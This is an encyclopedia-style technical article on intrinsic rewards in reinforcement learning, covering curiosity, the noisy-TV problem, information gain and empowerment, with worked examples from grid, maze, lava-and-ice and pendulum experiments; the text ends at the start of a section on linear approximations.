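# Controllability as an intrinsic objective: empowerment and curiosity about what an agent can influence

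## Intrinsic reward, noise and control

Controllability is the degree to which an artificial agent's actions determine what it experiences next. Researchers use it to give an agent something to pursue when nobody has set it a task. Some reward the agent for having control over its future, a quantity called empowerment. Others reward curiosity, meaning encounters with things the agent cannot yet predict, but only for the parts of the world that its actions change. Both approaches belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The simplest kind of artificial curiosity leads agents to keep watching noise, and both approaches try to avoid this.

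### Rewards, and what happens when they are rare

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece in a game. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal all or part of the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which may be random, giving each action a probability. A reward function assigns a number to each step. In the standard set-up, which Murphy (2024) lays out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent aims to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Many versions discount rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

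Learning of this kind makes actions that preceded high reward more likely and the rest less so. If the reward is zero almost everywhere, the agent has no differences in reward to learn from, a problem called sparse reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where it could step forwards, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. They gave it one point for reaching the room farthest from its start. With that reward alone, the agent did not find the goal in any trial, so it never received a reward to learn from.

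A designer can add small rewards by hand for states that look promising, but the agent may exploit them. Murphy imagines a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The designer can write these rewards in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but must still know in advance which states are promising.

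An intrinsic reward avoids that requirement because the agent computes it from its own experience. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) writes the total reward as r = r_ext + β·r_int, where r_ext comes from the task, r_int comes from the agent, and β sets the balance between them. When Burda and colleagues added a curiosity reward in the maze, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. A more radical proposal is to drop r_ext and use intrinsic reward alone.

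Sparse rewards occur in training language models to reason, as well as in mazes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that usually only the final answer is rewarded for correctness, while the intermediate steps earn nothing. Intrinsic rewards are again being used there to supplement the correctness reward.

### Curiosity as prediction error

The simplest curiosity reward needs a forward model, a learned predictor of what the agent will observe next given what it observes now and what it does. The agent acts, compares the outcome with the forecast, and collects the surprisal:

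r_int = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

With base-2 logarithms, the reward is measured in bits. It is 0 bits for an outcome to which the model gave probability 1, 1 bit for probability 1/2, and 10 bits for probability 1/1024. Many implementations instead use the squared prediction error, which is equivalent up to scale and a constant if the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width.

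Rewarding surprise is appealing because it keeps the agent exploring. The model trains on whatever the agent meets, so a surprising place becomes less surprising with each visit, and the agent gets more reward by moving on. Jürgen Schmidhuber built systems that worked this way in 1990. Burda and colleagues later tested the idea at scale, with no task reward, and found that agents of this type scored more points than a randomly acting agent in at least 70 per cent of 48 Atari games. Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, shows how this can happen. Losing the last life resets the bricks to an opening pattern that the model already predicts well, so the agent gets more reward by staying alive, and it scores points as a by-product. The result depends partly on the games, which were designed to lead human players from one novelty to the next. In some games, where novelty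 and score were only weakly related, the curious agent did worse than random play.

It also matters what the model predicts. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) point out that some training methods for language models give a "curiosity" bonus based on how improbable the model's own response was. This bonus measures surprise about the agent's output, whereas they would reserve the word for its older sense, which concerns how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

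### Why noise pays

The loop relies on prediction errors shrinking with practice, but they do not shrink when the agent watches tosses of a fair coin. Even a perfect model assigns heads and tails probability 1/2 each, so every toss gives a reward of 1 bit, no matter how many the agent has seen.

Entropy, H = −Σ p·log₂ p, is the average surprisal of an outcome under its true probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a two-headed coin has 0, and a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Even with a perfect model, the expected curiosity reward for a step equals the entropy of its outcome, so an agent that maximises the reward will look for the highest entropy it can find. Burda and colleagues add that a weak learning algorithm, a model too simple for its subject or a partial view of the state can also keep prediction errors high, even without true randomness.

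Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, illustrates the point with two extreme situations. An agent that stays in the dark soon predicts everything and earns no reward. An agent in front of a screen of white noise can never predict the next picture, but it has as little to learn there as in the dark. If the screen has 100 by 100 dots, each black or white with equal chance, every frame carries 10,000 bits of surprisal, probably more than the agent would get from any door in the building.

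Schmidhuber had identified the problem much earlier. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he observed that a controller rewarded for its model's errors will concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts of its environment, and he proposed rewarding improvement in the model, or learning progress, instead. One common form of learning progress compares the probabilities the model gives an observation before and after training on it. For white noise, the two are about equal, so the reward is roughly zero. Schmidhuber tested the idea in a small world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The experiment made no other comparison, so it shows that learning progress is a good guide, but not how much it gains over rewarding error.

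### Uncertainty that more data removes

The argument depends on the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, as the reducible part of the total uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the irreducible part.

An example with two bent coins separates the part of surprisal that an agent can learn from the part that is noise. One coin lands heads nine times in ten, the other lands tails nine times in ten, and the agent receives one of them without knowing which. Heads and tails are equally likely to the agent on the first toss, so the expected surprisal is 1 bit. If the agent knew which coin it had, the expected surprisal would be 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is the information the agent can expect to gain about the coin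 from the first toss. After a few dozen tosses, the agent is almost certain which coin it has and has almost nothing left to learn, but a reward based on surprisal still averages 0.47 bits per toss indefinitely.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove the general rule for a predictor that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes:

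expected surprisal = information gain + remaining entropy

Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's model of the world, and the remaining entropy is how unpredictable the observation would be to someone who already knew how the world works. A curious agent should be rewarded only for information gain, but a reward based on prediction error also includes the remaining entropy.

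The boundary between the two is less firm than the coins suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that an ordinary coin toss is random only relative to a model that leaves out the physics. A model given the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which a short program can compute but a simple statistical learner can never predict better than chance, so for that learner they are effectively noise. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates out uncertainty that goes away only with data from a different source, not with more of the same. For example, another thousand indoor coin tosses will not show how the coin behaves in the wind.

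Separating the two terms is even harder in practice. Computing information gain directly requires the agent to keep a probability for every way the world might work, which is rarely feasible. Measuring learning progress has traditionally required retraining the model repeatedly. Elmoznino and colleagues tried using sequence models that adapt to new data without retraining, but proved that, in general environments, no reward built from a finite number of such a model's predictions always equals information gain on average. Hou and colleagues, who have their own learning-progress method, argue that most alternatives need either strong assumptions about the states or a great deal of data before they filter out noise, by which time the agent has wasted much of its exploration.

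Even when it works, learning progress can also reward an agent for learning about things it cannot influence. An agent beside a railway line, for example, could steadily improve at predicting when trains will pass, even though it can neither board nor stop them. Whether this is useful depends on the agent's purpose, but if the aim is to become able to do things, the agent's own influence looks like a better guide than learning progress.

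### Measuring influence

Measuring influence requires mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. In the earlier bent-coin example, the identity of the coin and the result of the first toss share 0.53 bits, whereas two separate tosses of a fair coin share none.

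Now suppose the agent places a coin on a table, choosing heads or tails, and someone then bumps the table, which turns the coin over one time in ten. The agent's choice is the input of a channel, and the face it later sees is the output. If the agent picks heads and tails equally often, input and output share 0.53 bits, by the same arithmetic as before. If it always picks heads, they share 0 bits, because an input that never varies conveys no information, even though the table behaves the same way. Channel capacity doesn't depend on how often the agent picks each side, because it is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input. For the bumped table, it is 0.53 bits. It is 1 bit if the table is steady, and 0 if someone picks up the coin and tosses it fairly whatever the agent did.

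Surprisal ranks these tables in the opposite order. An agent with a perfect model gets 0 bits of surprisal from the steady table and 1 bit from the tossed coin.

### Control as the goal, or as a filter

The more direct use of this idea is to make control the objective. Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations or state. An agent that maximises it moves towards situations in which it could bring about many different outcomes. A screen of white noise adds nothing to empowerment if the agent's actions don't affect it.

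The other use keeps surprisal as the reward but changes what the forward model predicts. The model predicts a compressed description that keeps only what the agent's actions affect, rather than the raw image. Usually, a network learns this description by inferring which action led from one observation to the next. Leaves blowing in the background then no longer affect the prediction or the reward. Burda and colleagues, who tested such features among others, note that the description may also omit things that matter but that the agent cannot immediately affect.

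If the results of its actions are predictable, an agent with a filtered curiosity reward has no reason to stay anywhere once it has learned to predict them. By contrast, an agent rewarded for empowerment has as much reason to stay in a well-stocked workshop on the hundredth day as on the first. The same is true of any other place with many options, even if the options are pointless.

### Three kinds of noise

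Ambient noise is randomness that is present whatever the agent does, like rain running down a window. Action-triggered noise is randomness that the agent can choose to trigger but whose outcome it cannot control, like the roll of a die. Hou and colleagues make the same distinction using a television that is already on and one that the agent switches on with a remote control.

Useless controllable variation involves no chance. Anyone can set a four-dial combination lock to any of 10,000 positions, which gives them about 13.3 bits of perfectly reliable control. That control is useless if the lock isn't attached to a door, and no one can tell from the dials whether it is. Writers often call both the die and the lock "controllable noise", which makes it easy to miss that a fix for one may not work for the other. The eight cases that follow test each measure of control or curiosity against the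 rain, the die and the lock.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) illustrates two of these failures with a small machine that has a display and an alarm. The alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off the display, and skipping the inspection to play with the display. The display shows a digit that the agent picks and a colour that a fair coin picks. The agent already knows this rule, so it learns nothing from either. If it skips the inspection, then however long the alarm stays silent, the agent can't tell whether it will ever ring.

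Viteri and colleagues then work out exactly which policies maximise each reward. Under surprisal, every best policy skips the inspection because the random colour gives 1 bit of surprisal each time the display updates. Under empowerment, every best policy also skips it, because the digit gives the agent 1 bit of control at each update. They built the machine to produce this outcome, and the proof concerns ideal maximisers, not agents in training, so the result is little evidence of how often the problem arises elsewhere. It does show that replacing surprise with control is not enough by itself to make an agent find out what there is to know. Information gain does better in their analysis, because a policy that gathers strictly better evidence always has a higher undiscounted total if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability from the start.

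## Empowerment of an agent in a grid with a box

A player of the board game Othello with no better plan does well to increase "mobility", the number of moves open to them. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) saw the same rule behind many other preferences. Money gives a person more things to do later, and high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. They put the rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and proposed empowerment as a way to quantify an agent's options, for any agent with a sensor and a means of acting.

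The motive for empowerment was partly biological. Evolution gives an animal very little feedback about single decisions, and much of that feedback is death. A built-in preference for states with many options could guide the animal where it has no more specific instinct. The 2005 experiments show how empowerment behaves in two small simulated worlds, but they don't test this hypothesis about organisms.

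### From a loop to a channel

The model has three parts: the agent's actuator, which carries out an action A; its sensor, which delivers a reading S; and the rest of the world, R. Normally these form a loop. The reading influences the next action, the action changes the world, and the world produces the next reading. Klyubin and colleagues cut this loop to measure what the agent could do, whatever it usually does. The agent picks n actions in advance and carries them out without looking, and only the sensor reading after the last action counts. In a later paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues (2008) compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty body. Empowerment is then

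E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n})

Here Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions starting at time t, S_{t+n} is the sensor reading n steps later, and p(aⁿ) is the probability of choosing each sequence. This is the same channel capacity as in the example of the coin on the table, except that the input is a whole sequence of actions.

The maximisation scores a state but doesn't specify how the agent should behave there. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that an agent driven by empowerment calculates how it could affect the world without having to carry out those effects. For example, it could calculate E for each state within reach and walk to the one with the highest value. Recent work such as *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) therefore calls the quantity potential empowerment, to distinguish it from the effective empowerment that a particular set of behaviours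 achieves.

Open-loop empowerment, which fixes the actions in advance, can understate an agent's control. Suppose the agent must place the coin on its first turn, each placement turns out wrong one time in ten, and on its second turn it may place the coin again or leave it alone. If it has to decide both actions beforehand, the second turn doesn't help, and E is 0.53 bits. If it can check the coin between turns and repeat a wrong placement, the error falls to one in a hundred, and its choice of heads or tails conveys 0.92 bits. Salge and colleagues expected such feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. More recent work often includes it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), for example, lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far.

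### Many outcomes, reliably reached

Mutual information is symmetric, so the definition has a second form. With A for the whole sequence of actions and S' for the final reading,

E = max over p(a) of [H(S') − H(S'|A)]

The first term is the entropy of the outcomes, which is high if the agent can bring about many different ones. The second is the entropy that remains once the actions are known, which is high if the same actions can lead to different outcomes. Empowerment is therefore highest where the agent can reliably bring about many different outcomes.

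If every action has a certain outcome, the second term is zero. The agent then does best by making all reachable outcomes equally likely, so E is the base-2 logarithm of their number. An agent that can reach eight distinguishable readings has 3 bits of empowerment. With noise, 2 to the power of E is still an effective number of outcomes, which is how Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) explain the measure in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*.

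This form shows why ambient noise, such as Schmidhuber's white-noise screen, doesn't attract the agent. The noise adds equally to both terms, so its contributions cancel. Such noise can't raise empowerment, but it can lower it by hiding some of the effects of the agent's actions.

### The box

The first simulated world is an infinite square grid. At each step the agent moves one cell left, right, forwards or back, or stays put, and its sensor reports its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so

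E = log₂(2n² + 2n + 1)

This gives 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five, when the agent can reach 61 cells. The maximisation matters even in this simple case, because picking action sequences at random would favour nearby cells, whereas the maximising choice makes all 61 equally likely. Of the 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five actions, about 7 per cent end where they began and only one ends five cells to the left.

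Klyubin and colleagues then put a box in one of the cells. If the box is immovable, an agent that walks into it stays where it is, and five-step empowerment ranges from 5.86 bits (58 reachable cells) near the box to 5.93 bits farther away. An agent right beside the box cannot enter the box's cell. It also cannot reach the two farthest cells directly behind the box within five steps, because walking around the box takes two extra steps.

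If the agent can push the box by walking into it, and can see where it goes, the effect reverses. Empowerment rises towards the box, from 5.93 bits to 7.79. The agent can still reach at most 61 cells, but two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places, and each combination of positions counts as a separate outcome. At the maximum there are about 220 outcomes, roughly as many as the agent would have with ten steps on the open grid.

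If the agent can push the box but can't see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits at every position, the same as with no box. The sensor registers only the agent's position, which a box that gives way doesn't affect. If the box is immovable, seeing it doesn't change the agent's empowerment, because the box always stays in the same place and the sensor already reflects how it blocks the agent's movement.

### The sensor decides what counts as control

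The pushable box moves in the same way whether or not the agent can see it, but the agent's empowerment next to the box differs by almost 2 bits between the two cases. In a companion paper from 2005, also titled *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues explain why they made empowerment depend on perception. Someone can turn a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if we look at which page ends up visible, but different results if we look at what the person feels while turning it. Since there is no neutral way to choose where to look for an action's results, they chose the agent's own perceptions. They accept that this leaves out some of the agent's control. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result, even indirectly.

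Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows beforehand. Suppose pressing a button toggles a lamp on or off. An agent that knows the lamp's current state can choose whether it ends up on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent has no idea of the current state, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the agent does, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that knowing more about the current situation never lowers average empowerment and may raise it.

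A designer can steer the agent by choosing its sensor. An agent that senses only its location will look for places where it can move freely, while one that also senses the box will look for the box. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by including in the definition a step that selects which parts of the future state the agent is to control.

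Klyubin and colleagues also used an evolutionary search to find the sensor that gave an agent the highest empowerment. The agent lived on a grid with a signal source at the centre, and its sensor reported which of several nearby points had the strongest signal. According to Salge and colleagues, the best layout of these points depended on where the agent started. When it started at a moderate distance from the source, the points clustered around the source and roughly located it, but when it started farther away, they spread out and indicated only the source's direction. When the search varied the agent's possible movements instead of its sensor, many different solutions did equally well.

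Empowerment does not distinguish useful control from useless control. The companion paper considers an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, even if the flash were useless. The detached combination lock likewise provides useless control, and its 13.3 bits are more than double what five steps on an open grid provide. The agent would no longer be drawn to the lock if its sensor excluded the dials, but a designer would exclude them only if they already knew that the lock was useless.

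*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes the result as an agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings. Belikov doubts that any change to the agent's reward will solve this, and suggests changing the environment instead. If every action uses energy, and low energy makes movement unreliable, the agent has to leave the switch from time to time to recharge, though it could still return afterwards.

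### The maze and the horizon

The second world is a maze of 10 by 10 cells with walls between some of them. Five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46. Klyubin and colleagues compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with its average shortest distance to every other cell, a measure of how well placed it is for getting around. Cells with longer average distances tended to have lower empowerment.

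Calculating average distance requires knowledge of the whole maze, whereas calculating empowerment requires knowledge only of what lies within n steps. Salge and colleagues were cautious about generalising from the relation between the two, and knew of no general account of when it holds. It breaks down in the box world if the box is too far away for the agent to reach within the horizon. It would also fail in a maze with a predator, because average distance doesn't reflect danger. Empowerment can reflect danger without any change to the formula. Once the agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero, and states from which death is hard to avoid have low empowerment.

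Empowerment is uninformative when the number of steps is very small or very large. With one step, only the walls right next to the agent matter, so the middle of a small room has the same empowerment as an open field. With 100 steps, the agent can reach all 100 cells of the maze from any starting cell, so empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere. Too detailed a sensor also makes empowerment uniform. If the sensor records every action the agent has taken, all 3,125 five-step sequences produce different readings, and empowerment is 11.6 bits everywhere, even next to walls. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that can do and perceive everything has no reason to prefer one place to another, so empowerment is useful only when action or sensing is limited.

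Measuring empowerment over more than one step can also reveal control that doesn't show up in single steps. Belikov gives an example with two possible actions, 0 and 1. Nothing visible happens after the first action. After the second, the agent sees 1 if its two actions differed and 0 if they were the same. If one action is random, the result can't be predicted from the other alone, but the two together determine it, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

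Jung and colleagues found that a short horizon can be enough to identify important places in a standard test world for reinforcement learning. A taxi on a 5-by-5 grid has to collect a passenger from one of four marked locations and deliver them to another. Each attempted move has a 20 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Three-step empowerment was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, but it also rose around a location where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was on board, around the destination. These are the places a taxi driver needs to visit, though nobody had specified a task. The result is less surprising given that picking up and dropping off passengers are the taxi's only actions besides driving.

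### Calculating capacity when actions are unreliable

Counting outcomes is enough for the box and the maze, but the taxi's outcomes are noisy, so the agent has to calculate the best probabilities p(a). The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Arimoto and Blahut found independently (Fasoulakis, 2024, *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*). It requires p(s|a), the probability of each outcome s after each action a. It starts by giving all actions equal weight, then repeats two steps.

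The first step is to measure how distinctive each action's outcomes are, compared with the mixture that all the actions produce at their current weights:

d(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) · ln[p(s|a) / p(s)], where p(s) = Σₐ p(a)·p(s|a)

The second step multiplies each weight p(a) by e^d(a) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This shifts weight from actions that are easy to confuse with others to actions with distinctive outcomes. The weighted average of d(a) is the current mutual information. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) restates the guarantee that this value rises steadily towards the capacity. In practice, the calculation stops when the value barely changes.

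Take a coin that lies heads up. Action 1 is to leave it alone, which always gives heads. Action 2 is to toss it, which gives heads or tails with probability 1/2 each. At equal weights, the mixture contains heads with probability 0.75 and tails with probability 0.25. So

d(1) = ln(1/0.75) = 0.288

d(2) = ½·ln(0.5/0.75) + ½·ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.144

Multiplying the weights of 0.5 by e^0.288 = 1.333 and e^0.144 = 1.155 gives 0.667 and 0.577. Rescaled, these become 0.536 and 0.464. Further rounds continue in the same direction:

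| Round | Weight of leaving | Weight of tossing | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 |

At the limit, both actions are equally distinctive, so shifting weight between them gains nothing. The bumped table, where either placement goes wrong 10 per cent of the time, has a higher capacity of 0.531 bits. Its two actions are equally reliable, so equal weights are already best and the algorithm leaves them unchanged.

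The tossed coin is an example of action-triggered noise, which empowerment doesn't ignore completely. The agent controls whether the toss takes place, and if the coin was showing heads, tails would prove that it did. But the option of triggering a random device gives at most 1 bit of empowerment, however many outcomes the device has, because the agent only chooses whether to trigger it. For example, an agent that can either leave a die showing one or roll it has 0.66 bits of empowerment, whereas each roll gives 2.58 bits of surprisal even to an agent with a perfect model. Empowerment also gives the agent no reason to keep tossing the coin, because the option of tossing it gives 0.322 bits whichever side is up.

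Treating all actions as equally likely avoids the need for the algorithm, but Jung and colleagues show that it can underestimate empowerment. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal weights, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because the agent nearly always ends up in the first state. The capacity is 1 bit, which correctly reflects a choice between two outcomes. The error can grow with the horizon. Jung and colleagues also studied a world of three states, one of them inescapable, in which the agent started from a state where it could always choose reliably between two outcomes. As the horizon went from one step to five, most of the possible action sequences came to end in the inescapable state. With equal weights, the effective number of outcomes fell from 2 to 1.14, while the maximised value stayed at 2.

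The algorithm's weakness is the amount of computation it needs. An agent with five actions has 5ⁿ sequences of length n, which makes 3,125 for five steps, about 9.8 million for ten and 95 trillion for twenty. Each sequence needs its own weight and list of outcome probabilities. According to Fasoulakis, the computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs times the number of outputs, with only a very slowly growing factor for the number of rounds. The inputs, which are the action sequences, account for most of this growth, since ten steps on the open grid can lead to only 221 different cells. Without noise, the agent could search outwards and count those cells, but with noise it has to compare the sequences, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes the calculation as soon becoming infeasible. Salge and colleagues describe one shortcut,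 which is to keep only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and build longer ones from where they end. Continuous positions and movements need other approximations.

### Ice, lava and walls

In the box and maze experiments, Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every cell, but no agent used it to decide where to go. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, built agents that use empowerment to choose their actions, and compared them with agents that had other intrinsic rewards. The agents move in a grid with walls, lava and ice. Stepping into lava kills the agent and ends the episode. On ice it slips and can't control where it ends up. The agent starts in a corner room, which it can leave only through a narrow gap between walls and lava. The gap leads to a larger area, with a short route across the ice and a longer, safer one around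 it.

The simpler of Mantiuk and colleagues' two designs is a tabular agent, which keeps a table counting what has followed each action at each position and heading. It can move forwards, turn left or turn right. They gave it one of several rewards. Novelty is −log of the share of the agent's time spent in a state, so rarely visited states give a higher reward. Information gain is how much the agent expects one more observation to change its transition table. Empowerment is the one-step version, which they calculated with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. They also tried the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment. Each agent had 10,000 steps, and they repeated each run five times.

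The empowerment agent stayed where it started. It never died, but it discovered almost nothing. Salge and colleagues had warned that the measure was not designed for exploration, because an agent whose empowerment is already high has no incentive to learn about the rest of its environment.

The problem is worse in this experiment because the agent doesn't know the true transition probabilities and calculates empowerment from its own table. *Active Inference* (2026) calls this subjective empowerment, as opposed to objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities. For a state the agent has never visited, the table initially forecasts that all states are equally likely to follow, whichever action the agent takes. The choice of action then conveys no information about the next state, so the unvisited state has a subjective empowerment of 0 bits, even if its objective empowerment is higher.

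Even an agent with a perfect table would have had little reason to leave. On ordinary floor, turning left, turning right and moving forwards lead to three different combinations of position and heading. This is true even when the agent faces a wall, because a blocked move changes nothing while a turn changes its heading. One-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits on any ordinary floor cell, whether in a corner or in the open. A longer horizon would have distinguished corners from open floor, as it did in the maze. The result is strong evidence against one-step empowerment for exploration, but weaker evidence against empowerment in general.

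The information-gain agent discovered the most states but died often, because learning exactly how the ice behaves takes many slips, and some ended in lava. The agent that received the sum of the two rewards explored most of the playground and avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there. It had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths than the information-gain agent. The two rewards compensate for each other's weaknesses here because information gain encourages the agent to visit unknown floor before it knows that the floor offers any control, and empowerment discourages it from staying on the ice while there are still details to learn.

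### When the agent also learns what a state is

Working out the states from raw images is a hard part of the problem, and an agent given a table of positions and headings can skip it. Mantiuk and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that compresses its observations into an internal description and learns to predict how that description will change. They gave it images of part of the grid and ran it for a million steps.

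Two of the rewards had to change. Finding the best action weights was no longer practical, so the empowerment reward became the mutual information under equally likely actions. Jung and colleagues had warned about this simplification, but it probably matters less here, with only three basic actions, than in their example with 100. The change to information gain is more serious because the new reward includes the noise that true information gain leaves out. It is the difference between DreamerV3's descriptions of a state before and after the model receives the image. For a fair coin, this difference is 1 bit on every toss, the same as surprisal.

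In the original playground, the empowerment agent now explored all of its starting room but still didn't get through the gap. Combining the rewards helped again, though less clearly than for the tabular agent.

To separate danger from randomness, Mantiuk and colleagues then built four kinds of smaller world, each either harmful or harmless and either deterministic or stochastic. In the stochastic worlds, walls or balls that block the agent's path changed position at random. The agents first trained in these worlds on intrinsic reward alone. The novelty agent saw the least varied images and took the least varied actions. Its internal description kept changing slightly as it learned, so familiar places still registered as new. In the harmless stochastic worlds, the information-gain agent stayed near its starting point and watched the walls move, and it rarely reached the goal. A reward that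 includes noise would be expected to produce this behavior, so the result counts against DreamerV3's version of information gain more than against information gain itself.

In deterministic worlds, the empowerment agent settled in what Mantiuk and colleagues call a "comfort zone", close to where it had started or as far as possible from walls and lava. In stochastic worlds, no comfort zone lasted long because the obstacles kept moving, so the agent roamed continuously to keep its options open.

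For the final test, they put the trained agents into new worlds of the same four kinds, with different layouts or dynamics, and rewarded them only for the task. Agents previously trained on novelty or information gain did best in deterministic worlds, while those trained on empowerment did better in stochastic ones. Agents trained on a sum or product of information gain and empowerment generally did at least as well as those trained on either alone.

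## Empowerment of a pendulum and other continuous systems

An agent on a grid can count the cells it can reach, but a pendulum's angle can take any value. Almost any two different pushes leave the pendulum in slightly different positions. If an agent could choose a push and read the resulting angle with unlimited precision, one push could encode a whole book in the angle's decimal places. Its empowerment, the channel capacity from its actions to its later state, would be infinite. Restricting the agent to a finite list of actions doesn't solve the problem, because without noise nearly every action sequence still leads to a different state. Empowerment is then the same everywhere, as it was with the overly detailed sensor in the maze.

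Dividing the states into intervals makes counting possible again, but the boundaries create differences that don't exist in the world. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that can move 0.2 units along a line and rounds its position to the nearest whole number. It can reach two readings from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere.

### Blurring the outcomes

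Jung and colleagues added noise instead. Each action sequence then leads to a bell curve of possible states, and two sequences count as different to the extent that their curves don't overlap. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm still finds the best weights for the sequences, but measuring how distinctive a sequence is requires an integral over all states. They estimated this integral from 200 random outcomes per sequence. Because the estimate compares every sequence with every other, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences.

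At each step, their agents took the action that led to the state with the highest estimated empowerment.

The first test was a pendulum 1 metre long with a mass of 1 kilogram and a motor at its pivot. The motor could apply five different torques, from −5 to 5 newton metres, but gravity exerts a torque of 9.81 newton metres when the pendulum is horizontal. The motor was therefore too weak to lift the pendulum directly and had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. With a horizon of three steps, which gives 125 possible torque sequences, the agent swung the pendulum up from its hanging position and kept it balanced. It behaved almost like an optimal controller that Jung and colleagues had calculated with the explicit goal of getting the pendulum upright as fast as possible.

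The second test was a simulated bicycle that falls over unless the rider steers or leans. Once it leaned more than 12 degrees, it counted as fallen and had zero empowerment. An agent with a three-step horizon kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. In many of the cases where it failed, no controller could have prevented the fall.

The third system was the acrobot, two links that hang from a bar like a gymnast, with a motor only at the hips. With a five-step horizon, the agent swung up into a handstand and stayed there. Here, though, Jung and colleagues had built in some knowledge of the goal. The two basic actions, full force in either direction, are too coarse for balancing, so the researchers added a third action that used a conventional controller designed for the handstand. Far from the handstand, this action duplicates one of the other two, so it gives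 the agent an extra option only near the handstand and may itself have raised empowerment there.

In another pendulum test, the agent had to learn the physics from experience, using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The less certain the prediction, the closer the agent moved its empowerment estimate to the highest possible value. This encouraged it to try unfamiliar actions, whereas the table in Mantiuk and colleagues' grid gave unvisited states an empowerment of 0 bits. The agent settled into steady behaviour after three episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, an established algorithm that was given the goal as a cost function, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the states. It ended up somewhat better at the task, however. Much of the difference in speed may come from the models rather than from empowerment,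 because RMAX learned about each division of the state space separately, while Gaussian processes generalise from a few observations.

Jung and colleagues accept that empowerment would fail if the goal were to hold the pendulum at an oblique angle. They describe their tasks as survival problems, in which the agent must avoid states where it can no longer do much. Empowerment suits such tasks particularly well.

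### A linear channel

Comparing action sequences one by one is feasible only when there are few actions and the horizon is short. Salge and colleagues describe a much faster approximation, which treats the effects of small actions as proportional to their size. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) develops this approximation for long sequences of very short time steps. For a given state, the calculation goes as follows.

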